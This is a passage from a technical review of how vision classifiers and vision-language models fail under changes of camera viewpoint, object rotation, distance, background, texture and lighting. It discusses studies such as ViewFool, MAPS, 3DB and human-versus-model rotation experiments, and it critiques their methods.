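A single bad viewpoint is hard to use in practice, because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed position. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore searched for a whole cloud of bad viewpoints around each object. Their method chooses the distribution *p* that maximises

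$$\mathbb E_{v\sim p}\bigl[\ell(v)\bigr]+\lambda H(p)$$

where *v* is a list of six numbers for the camera's position and direction, and *ℓ* is now the classifier's loss. *H* is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger for a wider cloud, and *λ* sets how much the search values width. Without the second term, the best solution would be to shrink the cloud to the single worst view.

The group built a neural radiance field of each object from 100 images, so the method also works for real objects without a mesh. Radiance fields are differentiable, but computing the gradient through one 400 by 400 image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. The search instead draws 50 views per step and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the views with the highest loss. Over 100 steps, it renders 5,000 views per object.

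The main experiment used 100 digital objects and limited the camera to a range meant to keep them recognisable to people.

| Views | ResNet-50 errors | ViT-B/16 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views, used to build the radiance fields | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the allowed range | 54% | 48% |
| Views drawn from the cloud | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of the cloud | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the cloud, original object instead of its reconstruction | 91% | 88% |

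The paper calls its random views "random search", but the figures it reports for them are averages over 100 views per object. A real random search would keep the worst of the 100 and would probably find a failure for nearly every object. The comparison therefore shows that the clouds are much worse than typical views, but not that random draws would miss the failures.

Raising *λ*, the weight given to the cloud's width, from 0 to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of its yaw angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while ResNet-50's error rate within the cloud fell only from 92% to 89%.

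Dong and colleagues then reconstructed eight real objects from phone pictures, ran the search, and filmed each object from near the predicted viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame. An orange looks much the same from all sides, and Alcorn and colleagues likewise found that ball-like objects were much easier to recognise across poses.

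The group also published ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 images drawn from the clouds for ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Because the images were chosen to fool ResNet-50, these scores don't show how often the classifiers would fail on unusual views in general. Transformers did best. Choosing views that fool a convolutional network might favour them, but when the group chose views to fool a transformer, ViT-B/16, two other transformers still made the fewest errors of the nine other classifiers tested.

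A single Gaussian distribution can describe only one region of viewpoints where the model fails per run. The follow-up paper *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for its lack of diversity. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a mixture of several Gaussians and train classifiers on the views it produces.

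### How much a found failure matters

One failure proves that the model can fail. Its practical importance depends on how large the surrounding bad region is and how often the model will meet it. If *q(B)* is the share of scenes in use that fall in region *B*, and *e(B)* is the model's error rate there, the region contributes

$$q(B)\,e(B)$$

to the overall error rate. A region with an error rate of 89% contributes about 0.9 percentage points if 1% of scenes fall in it, and 44.5 points if half do. A camera on a warehouse ceiling might see most objects from a direction that someone with a phone almost never uses.

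An isolated failure adds almost nothing to the overall error rate, because a slight movement of the camera corrects it. Many isolated failures can still make the error rate high. Madan and colleagues found errors that formed no obvious region, yet ResNet-18 got a quarter of random scenes wrong. After a search, the experimenter therefore needs two random samples, one from around the failure to measure the size of the failing region and one from the conditions of use to measure how often such scenes occur.

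A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might find some. Ruan and colleagues propose a way to certify a radius around a viewpoint within which the model's prediction stays the same.

### Different scenes with the same activation

A search for failures looks for a small change in the scene that changes the network's answer, whereas Beilharz and Wallis use the same tools to look for large changes that the network does not detect. They call physically different scenes metamers if the scenes produce the same activation inside a network. The term comes from research on colour vision, where it describes different mixtures of light that look identical to a person.

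This search needs a differentiable renderer because it adjusts so many coordinates. The starting sphere has 16,000 vertices, or 48,000 coordinates, so finite differences would take 96,000 renderings per step for each camera view.

The study covered six networks. Two were versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on images with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape. The others were VGG, an older convolutional network; LPIPS, which uses VGG to predict how similar two images look to people; and the transformers CLIP and DINOv2.

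The researchers first reconstructed each target by matching its pixels directly, and recorded how similar the reconstruction's activations were to the target's. They counted a scene optimised on activations alone as a metamer if its activations were at least that similar. By this standard, their table lists metamers for 20 of 24 combinations of material and network (21 in the text), but for only 15 of 71 shape experiments.

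The similarity required to pass varies widely. VGG's translucent material passed at 0.635 because its threshold, the similarity reached by matching the pixels, was only 0.600. ResNet-50's brushed metal failed at 0.976 because its threshold was 0.977.

The most striking result was a spiky blob, produced by the search with the ordinary ResNet-50 when the target was a dragon. It looked nothing like a dragon to people, yet its activation was close to the target's, though it narrowly missed the threshold. Beilharz and Wallis infer that ResNet-50 treats a very wide range of shapes as equivalent. That may well be right, but they describe the study as a proof of principle, and some of the failures to find metamers may be due to the optimiser rather than the networks.

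In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) used a related method on a computer model of neurons in monkey visual area V4. They shaped a mesh to excite one model neuron as strongly as possible, then varied the mesh's pose and lighting separately to see which the neuron responded to. This too was a proof of concept, and the meshes had no texture.

### Tracing a score back to the scene

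The derivatives can also be useful without a search. In *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, Beresna and Fiume (2026) compute how strongly a number measured from an image depends on each material in the scene, and colour the scene accordingly. One backward calculation through Mitsuba 3 gives the derivatives for every material, including the effects of light that has bounced off several surfaces.

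One example used ResNet-50's score for "folding chair" in a rendered dining room. The resulting map highlighted a chrome wall on the left, and the researchers concluded that the network used reflections as well as the chairs.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Beresna and Fiume checked their derivatives by making small changes to the materials, but only for measures of glare and brightness, not for the classifier. The derivatives describe only very small changes, and their sizes depend on the units of each material property. A change to the wall might raise the scores of other categories just as much, leaving the decision margin unchanged. A direct test would replace the chrome with matt paint, render the room again and compare the margins.

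## Testing object pose, camera angle and distance

Turning an object or moving the camera changes which surfaces are visible and where they appear in the image. When the camera moves back, fewer pixels show those surfaces. Ordinary training methods do little to prepare a model for a change of viewpoint. Simple software can blur, crop or recolour a photograph to make an extra training image, but it can't turn a photographed chair round to show the back.

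### Turning the object or moving the camera

Turning an object by 30 degrees gives the same view of its surface as moving the camera 30 degrees around it in the opposite direction. However, turning the object changes which of its surfaces are lit but not the background, while moving the camera does the reverse. To test only the view of the object, an experimenter can move the lamp and background with the camera. MAPS moves the camera around a still object, but its background is a single colour, so only the lamp's position distinguishes this from turning the object.

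An in-plane rotation turns the object like the hand of a clock facing the viewer. The visible parts stay visible, though they may be upside down. An out-of-plane rotation hides some surfaces and reveals others, so it can hide the parts that identify the object.

Size needs separate control. An object of width *s* at distance *d* has a width in the image of approximately

$$w\approx\frac{F\,s}{d}$$

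where *F* is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. To keep *w* constant as the camera retreats, the experimenter can lengthen the lens in proportion to the distance. This also flattens the perspective, because the near and far ends of the object become more equal in size.

Rotating an object changes how many pixels it covers, even at a constant distance. A bus 12 metres long, 3 metres high and 2.5 metres wide covers about a fifth as much of the image from the front as from the side. The experimenter can keep this difference, as in real life, or move the camera closer to compensate. Either choice is reasonable if the results include the number of pixels the object covers. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the front view is hard because of its shape or its size.

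### Distance and elevation in MAPS

Galella and colleagues measured how nine scene factors affect the decision margins of 20 classifiers, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The test covered 100 categories from 20 groups, such as furniture, fish and musical instruments. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest predictors for every model, from AlexNet (56.5% accuracy on ImageNet) to the largest ConvNeXt tested (84.1%). Camera roll, which rotates the whole picture in its plane, and background saturation also had considerable effects. The direction, height and power of the lamp mattered less, at least over the ranges tested.

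Greater distance lowered the margin. The effect of elevation was strongly quadratic, which means that the margin was highest at moderate heights and fell faster and faster towards the extremes. As an invented example, suppose the margin is

$$m=2-3\left(\frac{e}{90}\right)^2$$

where *e* is the camera's angle above or below the object's level, in degrees. Raising the camera from 0 to 30 degrees lowers the margin by only 0.33, but raising it from 60 to 90 degrees lowers it by 1.67 and causes an error.

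The sampling gave extreme views a lot of weight. The group sampled elevation evenly across 180 degrees, apparently from directly above the object to directly below it, so a third of the images come from within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down. That share would have been 13% if the cameras had been spread evenly over a sphere. In most uses it would be lower still, because few cameras look at furniture from below.

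The models differed more in their sensitivity to other factors. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, are almost equally accurate on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and on the MAPS images, but they differ markedly in how strongly background saturation and light power affect their margins. Their accuracy therefore wouldn't help someone choose between them for a room with changing light. Across all the factors, AlexNet differed most clearly from the other models, and ConvNeXt resembled the transformers more than the older convolutional networks.

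### Missing photographs or missing pixels

Galella and colleagues presume that ImageNet has too few pictures from the troublesome distances and heights, but they did not count them. The weakness appears in all 20 models, which does not confirm this explanation because the models would also share the weakness if the test images contained too little information.

This second explanation is a strong alternative for the effect of distance. An object 200 pixels wide at the nearest camera position would be about 25 pixels wide at the farthest. ViT-B/16 divides an image into patches 16 pixels wide, so the distant object would be less than two patches wide.

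A model may fail to recognise a distant object because it is unusually small in the image or because it has lost detail. An experimenter could separate these explanations by shrinking a close-up until the object is 25 pixels wide and then enlarging it again. The object would then be its usual size but have only as much detail as in the distant view. If the model recognised it, the unusual size must have caused the original failure. If not, the loss of detail is the more likely cause, though the blur from enlarging the picture could also be the cause.

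Some evidence suggests that lost detail is only part of the explanation. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny shrank upright objects on a grey background. Most networks became much less accurate, but the best ones lost only a little, so the small objects were still recognisable. The best network had trained on 300 million images, which favours the explanation based on training. But it also takes images 475 pixels wide instead of the more common 224, so it may have received more detail.

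Elevation is harder to test because photographers tend to choose views that show an object well. People usually photograph a pizza from above, and a pizza seen from the side is a thin strip. A model could therefore fail on the side view because that view is rare in the training data or because it shows too little of the pizza. To help separate these explanations, the experimenter could count the training views and check whether errors follow the counts among views that people recognise equally well. The counting is feasible because the ImageNet3D dataset adds pose annotations to ImageNet photographs in 200 categories. The experimenter has to compare views within each category, since a high camera may be normal for pizzas and rare for wardrobes.

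### Which rotations cause the most errors

Abbas and Deny rendered 27,540 images of 17 objects, mostly vehicles and furniture, rotated 11 to 349 degrees from upright. Accuracy fell for all 38 networks they tested, by 29.5 percentage points on average. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for an EfficientNet trained with the Noisy Student method, and the largest was 45.5 points.

Out-of-plane rotations were slightly harder than in-plane ones for most networks, and all the networks did worst when the object was turned by 90 degrees. One possible reason is that an object seen from far enough away has the same outline from behind as from in front, only mirrored, so a half turn can change the outline less than a quarter turn.

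The researchers also compared turning only the object with turning the whole picture. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better when it turned with the object. The best networks' accuracy also rose when the researchers replaced natural backgrounds with plain grey. Abbas and Deny conclude that upright scenery helps the weaker networks, while the best ones lose accuracy when the object and the scenery don't match. How networks rank on a test of in-plane rotation can therefore depend on the background.

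The Noisy Student networks were very robust to rotation of the whole image, probably because their training included rotated photographs. That training did not make them fully robust to rotation of the object alone, either in or out of the image plane.

Combining changes reduced accuracy further. Rotating an object about all three axes instead of one lowered it by another 6 to 16.5 points. When the size also varied, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below the level for upright objects. The product of the accuracy under rotation and the accuracy under scaling predicted most of these results well. The correction for reference accuracy described earlier matters little here, because the researchers chose objects that are easy to recognise when upright.

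The networks' scores fell much less on real footage. They averaged 5.2 points lower on images from CO3D, a collection of videos in which people walk around everyday objects, than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. The two collections show different objects, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, people who film a chair rarely turn it over, and the rendered test consists mostly of views that such a video would never include.

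### People and models on the same rotated objects

Abbas and Deny inspected the best network's errors and judged that people would have avoided many of them. They later joined Ollikka and colleagues to test this. For each of 51 objects, the group rendered 180 random rotations and ran the EfficientNet on them. The group then kept one rotated view that the network got right (the easier image) and, if there was one, a view that it got wrong (the harder image). The network made no errors on six objects, so the set contained 51 upright images, 51 easier rotated ones and 45 harder ones, or 147 in all.

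In the two-choice task, the wrong label for the harder images was the one EfficientNet had given. For the other images, it was usually the network's second-ranked label. Half of the 24 participants first saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and the other half saw it for 150. Flickering coloured squares then appeared for half a second to interrupt further visual processing. The participants then repeated the task with no time limit and took two seconds per image on average. Each person saw each object in only one pose.

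| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
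| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% on average, so the lower scores are worse than they look. A viewer who knows the answer for a share *k* of the images and guesses the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so SWAG's 70.1% corresponds to knowing about 40% of the answers. Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% partly because the group counted any reply that matched neither label as wrong.

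People needed more time to recognise rotated objects than upright ones. When they saw an image for only 150 milliseconds, their accuracy held steady on upright objects but fell by about ten points on rotated ones. At 40 milliseconds, their score on rotated objects was close to that of the vision-only networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to gather more evidence or to pass signals back and forth between visual areas. The vision-only networks, by contrast, process every image in a fixed number of steps.

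Similar scores can hide different errors, so the group also measured error consistency. For two viewers with accuracies *p_i* and *p_j*, the expected agreement by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If *c_obs* is the share of images on which they actually agree, their error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

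Two viewers who each score 70% would agree on 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, *κ* is 0.5. The vision-only networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people who viewed the images for 40 milliseconds. For example, the networks all mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, while most people got it right. Very brief viewing therefore reduces people's accuracy to the networks' level without giving them the same weaknesses. The networks probably agreed with one another partly because of how the images were selected, since almost half of the rotated ones had already fooled a similar network.

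The gap between people and networks depends on which views are chosen. The group replies that EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, so finding a failure takes no special search. But such poses make up 47% of the rotated images, about three times their share among random poses. The vision-only networks averaged 54.2% on these harder images and 80.0% on the easier ones. If the harder images made up only 14.5% of the test, the average would be about 76% instead of 67%.

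Gemini's success is hard to explain because Google has published little about its training. The group mentions that vision-language models can re-examine the image using the two labels, which vision-only networks cannot do. Google may also have trained Gemini on more images of rotated objects, or even on images of these meshes, which were available online.

### Tests of newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have followed. In more recent tests, models mostly have to identify the rotation or the camera's position rather than name the object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open-source vision-language models correctly judged 84.2% of the time whether an object had rotated. When asked to place the angle in one of three ranges, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Commercial models did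 better but showed the same pattern. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a similar gap for rotated pictures of text. Many models could read both the original and the rotated version, but almost never predicted what the rotated version would look like from the original alone.

In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave models two photographs of the same scene and asked how the camera had moved. Guessing scores about 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.66, the best result for a vision-language model, and people scored 0.91. When the camera made only one simple movement, GPT-5 averaged 0.90, but it scored 0.46 when that movement was a roll.

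None of these results shows that newer models fail to name rotated objects. A model could name a mug equally well from every side because its internal features contain little information about the angle. A model could also detect that an object has rotated without recognising the object.

Old scores are also an unreliable guide to the newest models, which may no longer trail people on unusual poses as models did in 2024. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about spatial relations, such as which object was closer, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 89.5%, compared with 87.2% for people. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

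A lack of suitable training examples seems to cause some of the difficulty models have in reporting viewpoints. *Ultimate3D* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic images raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-13B, an open vision-language model, from 16.1% to 72.4% on object orientation and from 30.7% to 72.3% on camera viewpoint. Part of the gain came from answering in the right format, and the test images were from the same project as the training images.

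### Which visible parts go with errors

An average over viewpoints doesn't reveal what a bad view shows or hides. Leclerc and colleagues addressed this with the surface maps from 3DB described earlier, which give an accuracy for each point *u* on the object:

$$A(u)=\frac{\sum_i v_i(u)\,c_i}{\sum_i v_i(u)}$$

Here *v_i(u)* is 1 if the point is visible in image *i* and 0 otherwise, and *c_i* is 1 if the classifier is right. Painting these values onto the mesh gives a heatmap. On the mug, accuracy was high for the bottom rim and low for the inside. The low accuracy for the inside led to the experiment with coffee. Orientation mattered little for symmetrical objects such as tennis balls but a great deal for uneven ones such as drills.

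A low value does not prove that a part causes errors, because parts become visible together. For example, the inside of a mug is visible only from above, where the sides also look shorter. Similarly, the high value for the bottom rim might mean that mugs are easier to recognise from below, or only that the inside is hidden from that angle. The heatmap is most useful for suggesting experiments that change one part and keep the view fixed.

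### Unstable viewpoints in foundation models

A foundation model for vision turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use for many tasks. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for viewpoints at which a tiny camera movement changes these features greatly. They scored each viewpoint *v* by

$$\text{ins}(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}d\bigl(f(v),f(u)\bigr)$$

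where *N(v)* is the set of neighbouring viewpoints, *f* gives the features of the image from a viewpoint, and *d* measures how much two sets of features differ. The study covered nine models and two datasets: renderings of 8,200 household products, and real images from CO3D. For each model, the top 3% of viewpoints counted as unstable.

The group then used clustering to sort the unstable viewpoints into two kinds. At an accidental viewpoint, the camera lines up with the object so that its 3D shape disappears, as when a painting seen edge-on becomes a line. The others are views that the group believes were rare in training. Both reduced CLIP's accuracy when it matched images to category names:

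| Viewpoint | Product renderings (correct label in top five) | CO3D images (correct label first) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| Unstable, presumed rare | 42.6% | 68.5% |
| Unstable, accidental | 3.0% | 48.4% |

The sets of accidental viewpoints overlapped moderately between models, with an average overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sets of presumed rare viewpoints hardly overlapped, at 0.12. This makes sense if accidental viewpoints depend on the object's geometry, which is the same for every model, and rare viewpoints depend on each model's training.

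Agreement between models is therefore a useful clue to the cause of a failure only if the models learned from different photographs. The 20 models in the MAPS study had the same training set, so their shared weakness could come from either source. The models' sorting of images into accidental and other views is also imperfect, matching one person's labels on 2,000 product images 78.3% of the time on average.

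Models can sometimes classify objects correctly from accidental views. When Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a final layer on CLIP's features, it classified 63.2% of the accidental product views correctly. The layer may have used another shortcut, though, by learning that a thin line in this catalogue is usually a picture for the wall.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, compared newer models on photographs of 15 kinds of object. The models had to mark each object's pixels and name its category by comparing small patches with labelled examples from other camera angles. The examples came from four angles between 0 and 90 degrees in the easy version, and only from 0 degrees in the extreme version. Scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

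| Model | Easy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

DINOv3 was the most accurate model and among the least affected by the change of angle. SigLIP2 did badly even in the easy version, so most of its deficit has little to do with large changes of viewpoint. Lilova and colleagues attribute DINOv3's success partly to training on images without text, but the models also differ in their training data. The 0-degree view is the first frame of each video, not a standard front view. The test measures how well features carry over from one view to another, so a model could do well and still fail to name an upside-down chair.

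### Learned preferences and ambiguous views

A pose failure counts as a shortcut when the model relies on the usual view instead of the object's shape. For example, wheels at the bottom of the picture predict "car" in most photographs, but this cue fails when the car is on its roof. The failure is not a shortcut if the view is ambiguous, as with the mug whose handle is hidden. Abbas and Deny found examples of both. Their best network classified a tank turned by 90 degrees as a shield, which they thought a person would not do. It also confused a hammerhead shark with another kind of shark when the head was out of sight, as a person probably would.

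| Check | Preference for usual views | Ambiguous view | Too few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label the same image | mostly right | wrong or divided | wrong or divided |
| The experimenter renders the same view in more detail | little change | little change | fewer errors |
| The model trains on more views of this kind, with other objects | fewer errors | little change | little change |

The results are rarely as clear-cut as in the table, because training on more views can also teach a model to guess the likeliest object from a poor view. People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people scored almost perfectly, which shows that the images contained enough information to choose between two labels. But someone who sees a violin end-on may easily prefer "violin" to one wrong alternative and still be unable to name it without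 help. To decide whether a classifier with 1,000 categories should have recognised the violin, the experimenter would have to ask people to name it freely or choose from a much longer list.

A model's failure on a clear view that people recognise easily does not prove that it prefers usual views. In the experiments by Madan and colleagues described earlier, networks failed at camera angles that their training had covered evenly. The case for this shortcut is stronger if errors become more common as the view becomes rarer in the training set, and if other objects in the same pose get the same wrong label. For instance, Michalkiewicz and colleagues report that a model described a mattress seen from the front as a computer. They suggest that the training data contained many more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle. Counting the photographs could confirm this.

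## Testing background, texture and lighting

Moving a mug from a kitchen to a beach can affect a classifier's answer in three ways. The beach may be misleading context, which raises the scores of things that people usually photograph there. The two places may differ in clutter, meaning edges and other objects that make the mug harder to pick out. If the background panorama also lights the scene, the mug itself will look different on the beach.

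A renderer can separate the light from the scenery, because it can light the object with one panorama and show another behind it. Let $m_{b,l}$ be the decision margin with background *b* and the light of place *l*, where *K* is the kitchen and *B* the beach. Then

$$\text{effect of scenery}=m_{B,K}-m_{K,K},\qquad \text{effect of light}=m_{K,B}-m_{K,K}$$

To separate the effects of context from those of clutter, the experimenter needs a plain and a crowded version of each place, such as a bare kitchen wall and a full kitchen counter.

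### Backgrounds in 3DB

Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects from their 16 categories in 20 panoramas, at random positions, orientations and sizes. ResNet-18's average accuracy was five times higher in a factory yard than on a grey pier. The background mattered much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball. Each panorama also lit the objects, so lighting may be as good an explanation for this as scenery. An orange or a lemon is recognisable largely by its colour, which changes with the light.

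The group then rendered a single mug in 408 panoramas. The classifier did best in panoramas with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst in those with "indoor", "city" and "building". This is the opposite of what would be expected if it depended on familiar surroundings, since people keep mugs indoors. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the best backgrounds were clean and empty. They measured each background's complexity by applying a filter that turns edges bright and everything else dark, then averaging the brightness. The classifier got the mug wrong more often when the background had more edges.

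Clutter is therefore a better explanation than missing context, although the evidence is only a correlation. Rooms differ from open fields in their light as well as their edges. They also contain other objects that have ImageNet categories, such as desks and bookcases, and a classifier that can give only one answer may name one of those.

Some of the errors do look like effects of context. The classifier's second most common answer for the mug was "birdhouse" by a pond and "traffic light" on a sidewalk. Neither object was in the scene, but each is something one might expect to find there. Clutter may have made the mug hard to recognise, and the setting may then have influenced which wrong answer the classifier gave. The effect of a background can also depend on the zoom, as it did for the orange in the mountains.

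### Swapped backgrounds in photographs

Researchers have studied context for longer by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues used a simplified version of ImageNet for this in *Noise or Signal* (2020). In one set of images, called Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another photograph of its own category. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random category. The researchers measured a model's dependence on context by the difference in accuracy:

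$$\text{BG-Gap}=a(\text{Mixed-Same})-a(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

This comparison is better than one between pasted and original images, because both sets contain the same kinds of editing flaws. It also removes most of the effect of clutter, as long as both sets draw on the same pool of backgrounds and only pair them differently. The cut-out object keeps the light of its original photograph, so the method isolates context well but cannot show how a change of place affects the object's appearance. The test is still in use; for instance, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares recent vision-language encoders on it.

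Mixed-Rand treats every wrong background as equally wrong. To find out whether the degree of mismatch matters, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, combined cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet categories with 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had erased and filled in with software. They measured the distance between an object's category *i* and the background's original category *j* by

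$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

where *u_i* is the list of weights that a classifier's last layer uses to compute the score for category *i*. Two categories are close if the classifier looks for similar features in both. The final measure averages ten classifiers, after putting their distances on a common scale.

Accuracy declined with distance for all 35 models in the study, including CLIP, and was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest ones. In separate tests, placing the objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. With the object erased, six representative models still predicted its category 13.3% of the time on average, and about a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 categories closest to the right one.

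The decline depends on how one defines distance. Because the measure comes from classifiers, it risks being circular, so Bersch and colleagues also derived distances from separately pretrained models and found the same decline. Distances from the WordNet hierarchy or from CLIP's text features gave differently shaped curves. The result therefore concerns categories that look alike to vision models, which are not always the ones a person would group together.

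On a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. These were more often man-made settings, while natural scenes mostly produced the decline. This fits the mug's poor results indoors. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. Alternatively, a kitchen may raise the scores of many household objects at once, including labels close to "mug", such as "cup".

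They also used ViT-B/16 to see which category each patch supported in 75,000 composites. The model got some images wrong even though many patches supported the right category. Re-ranking the answers using the patches improved accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same images that the group had used to develop the method. But in most of the additional errors at large distances, few patches supported the right category, so re-ranking can do little to correct them.

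### How a background moves the margin

In models like CLIP, a background can shift the scores in a fairly simple way. The model turns the image into a list of numbers *e* and the text for category *k* into another list *p_k*, and the score is proportional to $e\cdot p_k$. If a new background changes *e* by *v*, the margin of the correct category *c* over its main rival *r* changes by

$$\Delta m=\gamma\,v\cdot(p_c-p_r)$$

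where *γ* is a fixed scale. The background helps if *v* points more towards the text for the correct category than towards the text for the rival.

Rendered images can show whether *v* depends on the object, because the same background can appear behind different animals. In *PUG*, Bordes and colleagues compared the direction of *v* across animals for nine vision-language models. The average similarity, where 1 means parallel, was 0.78 for changes of background, 0.15 for changes of texture and 0.06 for changes of size. Changing the background from a village square to a restaurant therefore moves the features of a penguin and a cat in much the same direction, while the effect of a new texture depends more on the animal.

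This matters when an application uses the margin to decide whether to trust an answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and the similar model SigLIP on images of birds pasted onto land or water. Like Wani and colleagues, they defined the margin as the lead of whichever answer the model chose. Each model answered only when its margin passed a threshold meant to accept 80% of images. For the combination of bird type and background that the models answered least often, out of four, the answer rate was 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points below the overall rate.

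The researchers placed each bird on several backgrounds and confirmed that the background itself changed the margin. As a control, they swapped one background for another of the same type. If swapping one lake for another changes the margin as much as swapping a lake for a forest, the type of place is not responsible for the change.

Using the highest score instead of the margin reduced the gap to between 4.0 and 6.2 points, but the accepted answers contained more errors. On NICO++, the photographic collection of objects in different surroundings, the change raised errors further and reduced the gap little or not at all for one of the CLIP models. Sahoo and colleagues therefore do not recommend one score for every use.

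### Texture

In 2019, Geirhos and others made images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People usually identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually identified them by texture. The images looked unnatural because software had blended two flat pictures.

Leclerc and colleagues repeated the idea in 3D by wrapping household objects and fruit in seven animal skins, including tiger, zebra and crocodile. They rendered the 56 combinations in one virtual studio, which kept the surroundings fixed. Whichever skin they used, ResNet-18 still correctly classified only about 5 to 10% of the images it had classified correctly with the original material.

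This drop shows that the classifier depends on some aspect of an object's usual surface, but not that it uses texture instead of shape. Its answers are better evidence of that, since they matched the animal skin more often than the object. The pitcher was an exception, which the classifier most often labelled "vase". After looking at the training photographs, the group suggested that vases have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

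Texture helps identify some objects in the test, so it is not purely a nuisance factor for them. A mug with tiger stripes is clearly a mug, but a lemon with crocodile skin has lost both its colour and its peel, and the group did not report asking people to label the images. It would be useful to render the same objects in plain grey as well. If accuracy fell just as far, the loss of the original material would explain most of the errors, and the new texture would mainly determine which wrong answer the classifier gave.

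### Liquid in the mug

The coffee experiment described earlier applies the same method to a smaller part of the scene. Leclerc and colleagues kept the mug and the studio the same and changed only the liquid. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

The 20.7% figure is strict because one different answer among all the mixtures disqualifies a viewpoint. Testing more mixtures could lower the figure but not raise it. The experiment shows that the mug's contents affect the classifier's answer, but the contents differ in brightness and colour as well as in kind. Testing a mug with a dark disc inside, or a mug of cola, would show whether the classifier responds to coffee in particular or to any dark interior.

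### Intensity, direction and colour of light

"Lighting" covers several scene factors with very different effects on an image. The rendering equation is linear in the light that the lamps emit, so the image of a scene with several lamps is a weighted sum of the images that each lamp would produce alone:

$$L=\sum_i k_i L_i$$

Here *k_i* is the power of lamp *i* and *L_i* is the image it produces at a power of 1, before conversion to screen brightness. With a single lamp, changing the intensity multiplies the light at every point by the same number. A camera can compensate with a longer exposure, though a real sensor adds noise in the dark. *DarkQA* (2025), which tests vision-language models on dim indoor scenes, therefore adds simulated sensor noise when it darkens an image. With several lamps, dimming one also changes how dark the shadows are relative to each other.

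Changing the direction of the light moves the shading, shadows and highlights, so it alters the pattern of the image as well as its brightness. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for robot models in simulation, separately varies the light's direction, its colour, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows.

The colour of the light affects the image's red, green and blue channels separately. For a matt surface, the brightness in each channel is roughly the strength of the light in that channel times the share of it that the surface reflects. Suppose a lemon reflects 90% of red light, 80% of green and 10% of blue. It looks yellow under white light, red under a pure red lamp and almost black under a pure blue one, and changing the exposure can't restore the yellow under either coloured lamp.

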